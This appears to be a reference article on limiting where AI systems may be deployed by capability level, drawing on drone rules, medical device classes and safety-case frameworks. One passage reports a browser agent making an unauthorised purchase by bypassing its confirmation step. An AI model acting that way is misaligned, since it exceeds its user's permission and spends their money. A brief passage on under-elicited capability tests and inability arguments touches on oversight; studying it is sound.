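# Regulating where an AI may be deployed according to its capability level

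## What it means to limit an AI by where it is deployed

Capability-based deployment limits restrict which machines, controls and networks people may connect to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, depending on how capable the system is. Such a rule might allow a modest model in a toy but not in a car, or allow a very strong model to answer questions in a chat window but not to connect to a power company's control network. Parts of the idea already exist. Regulators classify drones by the injury they can cause and medical software by the decisions it affects. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on risky uses and others on very large models, and several AI companies have set capability thresholds above which they promise extra safeguards. Proposals to combine these parts into a single rule are recent and mostly untried. It is uncertain whether anyone could enforce such a rule,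 and whether it would restrict the deployments that cause harm.

### The parts of a deployment surface

A deployment surface is the setting through which an AI system acts, and it has three parts. The form factor is the kind of product that contains the AI, such as a chat window, a toy, a drone or a humanoid robot. The actuators are the devices the AI controls that turn a signal into a physical effect, such as motors, valves, brakes or pumps. Network access covers the networks, software tools and data the AI can reach.

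A regulator can learn little about a robot's risks from its form factor alone. A humanoid robot with weak, padded arms and no internet connection can bruise someone in the same room. With stronger arms, it can break bones. If it is linked to a central server, one bad update can reach every robot of that model on the same day. Robot engineers already have reason to treat physical abilities and connectivity separately. *ECM Contracts* (2026), a proposed specification for the software modules that run robots, lists physical permissions (the zones a robot may enter, how near it may come to people, how much force it may use) separately from permissions to read data and permissions to contact outside services. Under such a scheme, giving a module access to the camera feed does not also allow it to grip harder.

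An older term for much of the same idea is "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. The standard example is internet access. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the term in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) and recommended auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, even if the underlying model stays the same.

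Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, tried to measure how much difference the deployment surface makes. They graded an AI agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) by how much it can change its environment, from observation only up to near-complete control, and by whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. The two grades combine into a score from 0 to 5. An agent with tightly limited powers in a physical environment scores 3, the same as an agent with much wider powers whose outputs reach the world only through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI that recommends trades with one that executes them, and a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis with one that administers treatment through a connected device. Both systems in each pair could use the same underlying model.

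Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a heuristic, and it leaves out cases such as an agent that spends money through a website. This agent has no human intermediary, so its environment is not mediated in their sense, but it moves no physical object either. Many consequential actions are like this, so the definition of a surface needs to list network access separately instead of treating it as a weaker form of physical control.

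### Capability, autonomy, agency and permission

People who argue about whether an AI is "too powerful" for some job often confuse several properties, including capability, autonomy and agency. Capability is what the system can do, as measured by tests or inferred from the computing power used in training. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the range of tools available.

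Their contrast between two agents shows why autonomy and agency need separate names. One agent can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously, doing large numbers of sums with nobody watching, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. A regulator worried about unsupervised operation would scrutinize the calculator agent, even though it can do almost no damage.

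Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the computer fixed, give the agent a single request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and describe five versions of it. In the version with the least autonomy, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help. In the version with the most, the user can only watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent's skill is the same in all five. The researchers use this thought experiment to argue that autonomy is a design decision, and they build on it to propose third-party "autonomy certificates".

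Usage data also indicate that some of an agent's autonomy comes from its users' habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. For the longest-running 0.1% of turns, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas capability gains alone would be expected to produce jumps. Anthropic concedes that working time is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a better model may finish sooner. Newer users let the agent run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

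Permission is what someone with authority has allowed, and it does not follow from any of the other properties. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating Capability from Permission* how their employer, ExxonMobil, assigns permission. Reviewers grade an agent's capability from C1 to C5, and the grade sets the highest level of autonomy, from A1 to A5, that they may consider. They then assess the risk at that level and lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person invokes every action, the application goes back for redesign.

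The company runs two of its systems below their ceilings. A data-engineering agent that can plan and carry out repairs to drilling data on its own (C4) works under human supervision (A3), because an unchecked repair could corrupt downstream systems. An assistant for oil-field engineers could execute tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because its conclusions are hard to verify and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo. The company is describing its own choices, so these examples show that a company can apply the separation, but not whether it chose the right levels.

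In robotics, *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes tying each permission to one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot permitted to move goods in a warehouse would need a new permission to carry meals in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both places. The proposal comes from a company, Wybe Labs, and no authority has adopted it. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, sets three conditions for deployment: demonstrated technical support; permission under law, contract and internal policy; and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one of these conditions does not establish the others.

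The four properties are distinct but not independent. Giving a model new tools can raise its measured capability without retraining. Each component of ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent rates only C3, but the assembled system rates C4 because it can chain detection, diagnosis and repair. Eide and Holt's treatment of capability as fixed while permission varies with context is therefore too simple if "capability" means what a whole system can accomplish. Anyone who writes a rule in terms of capability has to specify whether the grade belongs to the bare model or to the model with its tools.

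### The general form of the rule

In these terms, most rules and proposals in this field allow a system of capability *c* to be deployed on surface *s* if its developer or operator has supplied evidence *e*. The evidence required can vary with both *c* and *s*. A weak model in a chat window might need none. For some combinations, no available evidence would suffice, so the rule is effectively a ban.

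A safety case is one format for *e*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the conclusion does not apply. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and the scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The scope includes the surface, so an argument made for a chat service does not carry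 over to the same model in a vehicle.

### Minimum rules and maximum rules

The general form does not specify whether greater capability should count for or against deployment, so it covers two different kinds of rule. A minimum rule opens a surface *s* only to systems that have proved reliable enough for it. It requires *r* ≥ *r*<sub>min</sub>(*s*), where *r* is a system's measured reliability and the threshold is higher for more delicate surfaces. A maximum rule applies once a system is capable enough to be dangerous on a surface. If the system's capability *c* exceeds *c*<sub>max</sub>(*s*), the rule either closes the surface to it or requires further safeguards.

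The argument for minimum rules is that a capable AI can still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. They suggest that an organisation set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sealed trial into real use, and that the thresholds rise with the agent's autonomy. They note that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

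Rules that set a maximum capability level rest on the argument that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which safety researchers call an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains the idea with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). Of the three, only inability disappears as the robber grows up. Company thresholds follow the same pattern. A developer can rely on the model's inability below the threshold, but above it must show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

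The same test result can count for or against deployment, depending on whether a rule sets a minimum or a maximum capability. Suppose an agent scores 95% on a test of operating unfamiliar computer systems without help. Under a minimum rule for office software, the score is a reason to admit it. Under a maximum rule for industrial control networks, the score is a reason to keep it out, because an agent with that skill could reach equipment that its operator never meant it to touch. Developers applying under a minimum rule gain from an inflated score, so examiners must guard against tests rehearsed in advance. If the rule sets a maximum, developers gain from a low score, and examiners must consider whether testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a margin in their sketch for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software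 around the model.

The two kinds of rule require different readings of the same data. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, then in four attempts it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, about 94%, and every time with probability 0.5⁴, about 6%. The 94% is the relevant number for a maximum rule, since someone bent on harm can keep trying. The 6% is the relevant number for a patient or passenger, who needs the model to be right every time. The gap is narrower for strong models on easy tasks, but it persists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models all scored 100% when any success in a group earned credit, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across attempts and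 variants.

A surface can be subject to both kinds of rule at once, so that a system must be reliable enough but not too capable. Whether any system can meet both requirements depends on how closely reliability tracks capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated (their confidence more closely matched how often they were right), but smaller models were often at least as consistent from one run to the next. A small model may therefore pass both tests for a narrow job. If a job needs broad judgment, only models above the capability cap may be reliable enough, and the two rules together would amount to a ban, whether or not their drafters intended one.

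For the same reason, precedents need to be cited carefully. Aviation authorities certify flight software against targets such as no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This sets a minimum standard, so it is a good precedent for requiring proof of reliability before a machine enters service, but not for refusing a system because it is too skilled. Drone categories get stricter as the possible injury grows, but they limit the aircraft, not the intelligence of whatever is flying it. Anyone who cites either precedent in favour of capping AI capability on a deployment surface still has to argue for the cap itself.

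### One model on four surfaces

For example, the same general-purpose model, with its trained parameters unchanged, could run in a chat window, in a browser agent that holds a user's payment credentials, in a delivery drone, or in software that sets insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

In a chat window, the model produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The usual failure is bad advice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice. A reader who knows enough to be suspicious can prevent the harm by checking. But when the reader intends harm and wants help with, say, a pathogen, the provider is the only party in the conversation who can step in, by having the model refuse or by closing the account. A maximum capability rule may therefore be quite useful for chat, while a minimum rule adds little.

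The browser agent can spend money before anyone reads its output. OpenAI's Operator, an agent of this type, made a purchase that its user had not authorised, bypassing the confirmation step that should have prevented it. The shop may still cancel an order, and the card issuer may block or reverse a payment. The model's provider may have too little information to step in. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into a single session, or see whether a person reviews the result afterwards. In its sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half were software engineering, so these figures are weak evidence about agents with access to bank cards.

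If the model flying the delivery drone misjudges a gust or misses a cable, several kilograms can fall onto a street. A remote pilot could take over if the radio link works and there are a few seconds' notice. Switching the system off in mid-air would make the drone fall. A more dependable protection is a simpler flight controller, separate from the model, that keeps the aircraft within fixed limits of height and area and lands it when something goes wrong. The main question here is whether the system fails rarely enough, which a minimum rule would address, although a model capable of planning an attack would raise the other question too.

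Insulin leaves the least room for correction. Too large a dose can cause unconsciousness or death, too small a dose over a long period is also dangerous, and the patient may be asleep while the pump is running. If the software only recommends a dose, a nurse or the patient can reject it. If it controls the pump directly, the last safeguard may be a maximum dose built into the pump. Eide and Holt consider a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. They think the robot should recognise that it is not permitted to give medication, decline, call the nursing staff and record the exchange, however well it could do the job. A pump can injure only the person wearing it, but if its dosing software is connected to a central update service, a single faulty version could reach thousands of patients before any of their doctors noticed a pattern.

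## Grading machines by the injury they can cause: drone rules

Drone regulators set detailed permissions according to how badly a drone could injure someone. European and American rules started with small aircraft flown by a person who could see them, and regulators are now extending them to aircraft that software flies out of sight. This makes them the closest physical precedent for limiting where an AI may act.

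### European categories and class marks

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sorts drone flights into three categories. In the open category, an operator needs no prior permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg at take-off, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally within the pilot's sight, keep clear of crowds, carry no dangerous goods and drop nothing. A flight that breaks any of these conditions falls into the specific category. Its operator must either send the national aviation authority a risk assessment and obtain an authorisation, or declare that the flight follows a published standard scenario. The certified category covers the most hazardous flights, such as those that carry passengers. The authority certifies both the aircraft and the operator, much as it would for an airline.

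Within the open category, a drone's class mark determines how close it may come to people not involved in the flight. The limits in the table come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* and the Commission's operating rules. Classes C5 and C6 are for standard scenarios in the specific category.

| Class | Main physical limits | Where it may fly |
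|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g; 19 m/s | Over uninvolved people, but never over crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules (J) transmitted to a human head; 19 m/s | Where the pilot expects to pass over no uninvolved person |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | 30 m from uninvolved people, or 5 m in a low-speed mode of 3 m/s |
| C3 | Under 25 kg and under 3 m across | 150 m from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas |
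| C4 | Under 25 kg; almost no automatic control | As for C3 |
| C5 | As C3, with an independent way to end the flight | Over ground the operator controls, within sight |
| C6 | As C3, with a top speed of 50 m/s and an independent way to end the flight | Over ground the operator controls, beyond sight |

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so speed matters more than weight. A 250 g drone at 19 m/s carries about 45 J. A 4 kg drone carries 18 J at 3 m/s but 722 J at 19 m/s, which explains why a C2 drone may fly so much closer to bystanders in low-speed mode. Flying slowly doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, though. Dropped from 30 metres, the same 4 kg drone would hit the ground with more than 1,000 J, ignoring air resistance. EASA's guidance, *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, therefore advises pilots to keep a C2 drone at least as far from bystanders horizontally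 as it is above the ground.

### Flights that no pilot can stop

A flight's category also depends on its autonomy, although the main list of conditions for open flights does not mention it. The European Commission defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. In the open category, the operator must name a remote pilot for every flight, and that pilot must be able to keep control of the aircraft, except when the radio link fails or the aircraft is a free-flight model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which contains the companion product rules, defines a remote pilot as a natural person, so software cannot be the pilot. A flight without such a pilot breaks the open-category conditions and needs an authorisation in the specific category. The rules for that category provide for autonomous operations if the operator properly allocates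 the pilot's duties for every phase of the flight.

EASA confirms this reading in an FAQ answer, *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), explaining that autonomous drones need more thorough verification than the open category's system can provide. It allows automatic drones in every category because they follow a route set before take-off while a pilot stands ready to take over. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, adds that a drone that flies home by itself after losing its radio link is only carrying out a pre-programmed procedure, so this does not make the flight autonomous.

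EASA's answer and the regulation define autonomy differently, however. EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot because its AI copes with unforeseen emergencies. Under the regulation, autonomy depends only on whether the pilot can intervene. A drone with a working manual override and a model that can handle almost any emergency is therefore autonomous under EASA's description, which would exclude it from the open category. Its flights are not autonomous under the regulation, so it could qualify. A crude drone with no override would be excluded under the regulation but not under EASA's description. The regulation is binding and EASA's answer is only guidance, so permission probably depends on whether the pilot can intervene, regardless of how capable the autopilot is.

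Class C4 is the exception, because it restricts the automation itself. A C4 aircraft may have stabilisation that does not directly affect its path, and a preset response to a lost link, but no other automatic control modes. Its maker can leave out the remote identification and airspace-warning functions that a C3 drone must have. The class suits traditional model aircraft. It is the closest these rules come to a cap on onboard software, but it excludes a function regardless of how capable it is, so a simple autopilot that holds a compass heading is ruled out along with one that could plan a whole mission.

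Regulators require C5 and C6 drones to have a mechanism that lets the pilot end the flight by forcing the drone down and preventing it from continuing horizontally under power. This mechanism must be independent of the automatic flight control. A C6 drone also needs a system that keeps it inside a programmed volume of airspace, and the mechanism for ending the flight must be independent of that system too. The pilot should then be able to bring the aircraft down however badly the main software fails, even if nobody understands why it failed. This makes the protection attractive for AI pilots whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

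### A delivery route through SORA

Operators who need an authorisation commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added version 2.5 to the agency's guidance. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which contains the method, describes its purpose as determining the evidence and assurance an operation needs, in proportion to its risk. SORA thus sets out in detail, for aircraft, what evidence should be required to open a given surface.

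A hospital might want to send medicines to a village clinic using a drone 1.8 metres across with a top speed of 28 m/s. The drone would fly at 100 metres, beyond its pilot's sight, over farmland with about 40 people per square kilometre.

The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the aircraft's size and speed and on the population density beneath it. For aircraft up to 3 metres across and 35 m/s, the class is 3 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, 4 under 50, 5 under 500 and 6 under 5,000. Each tenfold increase in density raises the class by one. The hospital's route is in class 4.

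The air risk class reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft and runs from ARC-a, where an encounter is very unlikely, to ARC-d. Uncontrolled airspace below 150 metres over countryside is ARC-b. For a flight beyond the pilot's sight, the operator needs a way to avoid other traffic, which in ARC-b must remove about a third of the collision risk.

The two classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. Ground class 4 and ARC-b produce SAIL III. The SAIL sets how convincingly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, such as those for maintenance, crew training, the radio link and aircraft design. Low robustness generally requires only the operator's own declaration. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence such as test results, and high robustness requires a competent third party to check it. At SAIL III, the hospital needs high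 robustness for its operating procedures and medium robustness for training and maintenance, but only low robustness for the reliability of the aircraft's design. It must also show that the drone will stay within its planned volume, to a standard that rises with the number of people next to the route.

If the hospital adds a stop in a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class rises to 6 and the airspace becomes ARC-c, which together produce SAIL V. A well-tested parachute takes one point off the ground risk class and brings the SAIL down to IV. The operator could take off a second point by showing that most residents are usually indoors, under roofs the drone would not break through, but the SAIL would stay at IV because SORA never assigns less than that in ARC-c. To get below IV, the hospital would first have to show that the local air traffic is lighter than the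 class assumes. At SAIL IV, the design of the aircraft needs medium robustness and the operator's competence needs high robustness, so the operator must provide much more proof for the same drone than it did for flights over the fields.

SORA's calculation does not grade the software's intelligence. A better autopilot could help the hospital by avoiding more traffic or losing control less often, and the method does not penalise that skill, so SORA is a minimum rule in the terms of the previous section. Software that learned its behaviour from data may be harder to verify than a conventional flight controller, which could make the design objectives harder to meet. That difficulty would come from weak evidence about the software, and a learned controller with very little intelligence would face it too.

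### American limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small commercial drones under Part 107 of its rules. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg), fly no faster than 100 miles per hour and generally stay below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. The pilot must be able to direct the drone well enough to follow the rules, and needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time.

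Since 2021, Part 107 has had four categories for flight over people. Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 g) with no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. A Category 2 drone must not be able to cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) of energy. The figure for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds (34 J). Category 3 drones may not fly over open-air crowds, and may pass over other people only briefly or at a closed site where everyone has had notice of the flight. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate. The energy figures are not exactly comparable to the European 80 J, because the FAA limits injury and uses a rigid object as the benchmark. A drone that bends or breaks on impact may therefore carry well over 15 J and still qualify for Category 2.

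In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. A parcel company with a permit could run up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. A certificate would allow it a larger fleet and drones of up to 110 pounds, but would require a formal safety management system and bring closer FAA oversight. The proposal sorts the land under flights into five categories by population density and sets stricter conditions over the denser ones. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted technical standards instead of obtaining the full certification that airliners need.

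The proposed Part 108 also relies on highly automated aircraft with simplified controls, which a "flight coordinator" would supervise instead of steering by hand. The FAA regards dependable automation as a condition for flying out of sight at scale, whereas European hobbyists flying class C4 drones must do without it. The two positions are consistent if the aim is only to prevent accidents, because automation reduces some errors and introduces others, but they would be hard to reconcile if regulators feared capable software for its own sake.

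The most contested provision concerns right of way. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. Exceptions would apply around airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants the FAA to keep the existing priorities, which depend on how easily each type of aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The dispute is relevant to any rule that admits an autonomous machine to a shared space, because the FAA could make the drone's task easier by shifting part of the burden onto other people. A drone that relies on broadcasts can use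 less capable detection software than one that must spot a glider that isn't broadcasting, but only because the glider's pilot has to give way.

Part 108 is not yet law. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. The agency missed that deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Until it takes effect, companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight depend on waivers and other individual approvals.

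### Where the energy limits come from

The 250 g figure has a traceable origin. In 2015, an FAA task force had to decide which drones were too light to need registration. It took from earlier work an estimate that an object carrying 80 J has a 30% chance of killing someone it hits on the head. A drone that weighs 250 g and falls at its terminal speed of about 25 m/s carries roughly 80 J. The task force then multiplied five numbers to estimate deaths per flight hour:

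- one failure in every 100 hours of flight;
- a drone that covers 0.02 square metres when it lands;
- 10,000 people per square mile, or about 0.0039 per square metre;
- 20% of those people outdoors and unprotected;
- a 30% chance of death for anyone hit.

The product is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, or one death in roughly 20 million flight hours. Most of the inputs are rough. A drone that failed once in 1,000 hours could be much heavier for the same risk, and one that flew mainly over packed beaches would need to be lighter. The task force intended the threshold for registration only, but the same weight is now the limit for class C0 in Europe and Category 1 in the United States, where it helps qualify a drone to fly over people.

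Later experiments showed that kinetic energy alone can badly overstate the danger of a drone. In 2017, ASSURE, a university alliance that does research for the FAA, published tests in which a common 1.2 kg camera drone, the DJI Phantom 3, struck a crash-test dummy at about 15 m/s. The researchers repeated the impact with blocks of wood and steel of similar weight. By car-safety criteria, the drone had a 0.01–0.03% chance of causing a serious head injury, while the wood and steel had a 99–100% chance. The risk of neck injury was 11–13% for the drone, 63–69% for the wood and 61–72% for the steel. Yet a standard energy-based formula for falling debris gave a 98–99% probability of death from a head impact by any of the three. Because the plastic drone flexed and slid off the head, much of its energy never reached the skull.

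Crash-test dummies represent people in car accidents, and they may misjudge a small, fast impact on the top of the head. Researchers at Ohio State University therefore tested drones on five donated human bodies. They recorded one skull fracture in 35 head impacts at speeds of up to about 22 m/s. Five bodies are too few to give a reliable injury rate, especially for children or frail people. The result supports the ASSURE finding that drones are less dangerous than rigid objects with the same energy, but it also shows that a consumer drone can break a skull.

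This research supports limiting transmitted energy or actual injury rather than mass. A drone can qualify for the European C1 class either by transmitting less than 80 J to the head in an impact test or by weighing less than 900 g. A 900 g drone at its top level speed of 19 m/s carries 162 J, so it would meet the 80 J limit only if less than half of that energy reached the head. This is plausible for a soft foam aircraft but may not be for a compact drone with a metal battery case at the front. The manufacturer can still choose to qualify such a drone by mass, which requires no impact test.

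### What mass and energy leave out

The task force's calculation also assumes that nobody is aiming the drone at a person. It treats the drone as failing and landing at random. With 0.0039 people per square metre and a drone that covers 0.02 square metres, about one landing in 13,000 hits somebody, even before allowing for people who are indoors. If software or a hostile pilot steers the drone at someone, the probability of a hit approaches one and the estimate no longer applies. Better guidance makes an accidental impact less likely but a deliberate one more likely. A 240 g drone that can recognise and follow a named individual is still in the same weight class as a toy.

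Regulators have addressed some of the other omissions with separate conditions. Under the European Commission's rules, open-category operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 g, can transfer more than 80 J to a person, or has a sensor that can record personal data, unless it is a toy. A camera can therefore create a duty to register, but it does not change how close the drone may fly to a bedroom window, which other laws have to cover. Payloads count towards the weight limit, and the open category excludes dangerous goods. EASA also considers a class mark void if the operator attaches a payload outside the manufacturer's specifications, and the drone may then fly only in the specific category. These conditions restrict a heavy package more easily than a 30 g radio receiver that collects signals from phones.

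Another gap is that drones are classified individually, even when they fly as a swarm. Fifty drones of 240 g weigh 12 kg together, but each qualifies for C0 if it meets the other requirements of the class. A shared fault could bring them all down at once. In the specific category, an authority can address this risk because the risk assessment must consider the scale and complexity of the operation. American rules limit numbers more directly, to one drone per pilot in Part 107 and 100 active parcel drones per permit in Part 108, but these limits don't restrict how well the drones can coordinate.

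Security concerns have recently led the EU to consider a weight threshold below 250 g. According to DroneLife (2026), the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published in February, proposes registration and remote identification for all drones above 100 g, to make operators and pilots easier to hold accountable. A lower threshold would cover more of the small drones used for spying or smuggling. But weight is a poor guide to whether a drone will be used for either, and a 90 g drone built for the purpose would still be exempt.

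The rules for software updates also take no account of capability. The European Commission allows manufacturers to update drones they have already sold only if the update does not affect compliance. A C1 drone's compliance depends on factors such as impact energy, speed, noise, stable control and its response to a lost link. A manufacturer could replace a simple tracking program with a model that can identify people and plan the drone's route. If the drone still met those requirements and the pilot could still intervene, it would keep its C1 mark and could fly in all the same places.

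## Grading software by the decision it affects: medical device classes

Medical regulators grade software by how serious a decision is and how much the software contributes to it. Most medical software does harm through decisions rather than physical contact, for example through a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis, so there is no impact to measure as there is for drone regulators.

### American classes and routes to market

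The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, which need only the general controls that apply to every device, including registration, accurate labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II covers moderate-risk products, which also need special controls for their type, such as a performance standard or a required test. Class III covers products that support life or could cause serious injury, such as pacemakers. A new kind of device starts in class III by default.

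Most class I devices need no review before sale. For most class II devices, the manufacturer must submit a 510(k) notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can submit a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the device moves into class I or II and later products can cite it as their predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

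Successive findings of equivalence can place a device under a regulation written for a very different product. UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, following a plan set by their clinician. In its December 2025 clearance letter, the FDA (2025) found the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Both fall under a class II regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a reference to lung tests. The regulation has no detailed list of special controls, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

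The class and the route don't determine how much clinical evidence a manufacturer must supply. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and usability studies with patients and clinicians. The FDA (2023) lists two clinical trials in its record for BlueStar, an insulin calculator that uses continuous glucose readings and was also cleared through the 510(k) route.

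### The international matrix and Europe's Rule 11

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for classifying medical software that is not part of a physical device. One axis is the patient's situation. The situation is critical if a timely, accurate decision is vital to avoid death or lasting disability, and serious if the decision matters for avoiding long-term harm or needless treatment. The other axis is the role of the software's output. The output is used to treat or diagnose if someone will act on it immediately or soon, to drive care if it guides the next step, for example by triage, and to inform care if it only supplies options or background.

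The categories run from I, the lowest impact, to IV. The table adds the class that EU guidance pairs with each cell.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

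The European classes come from Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule depends only on the worst outcome of the decision, but under the guidance the class also depends on how far the software's output determines the decision. An independent body must assess every device in class IIa or above, so almost all software of this kind in Europe needs outside review. The class can also affect whether the software is high-risk under the EU AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Rule 11 as part of a revision of the device rules.

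UpDoc outputs a dose that the patient then takes, so the matrix counts it as treatment. Type 2 diabetes managed at home under a clinician's plan is probably a serious situation rather than a critical one, which puts UpDoc in category III and EU class IIb. Under the forum's definitions, a serious situation becomes critical if laypeople use the software without professional support, so the same calculator sold directly to the public would be in category IV and EU class III. Software that measured glucose and ran an insulin pump by itself would also be in EU class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. In the United States, the FDA has placed some automated insulin controllers in class II since 2019, so removing the patient's role in dosing does not necessarily change the class.

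A symptom chatbot is harder to classify. One that asks about chest pain and tells users whether to go to hospital drives care in a critical situation, which puts it in category III and EU class IIb. If it names the disease and users act on the answer, it moves to category IV and EU class III. The matrix does not determine US classes. The FDA has long chosen not to enforce device requirements for simple symptom checkers that match a list of symptoms to possible conditions. A chatbot that diagnosed heart attacks would have no obvious predicate and would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

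### What the FDA asked of an autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first device it authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels in the eye that can lead to blindness. It was meant for primary care offices with no eye specialist. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

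Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs. An independent reading centre graded wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, so the researchers compared the software with experts who had better images. The targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%.

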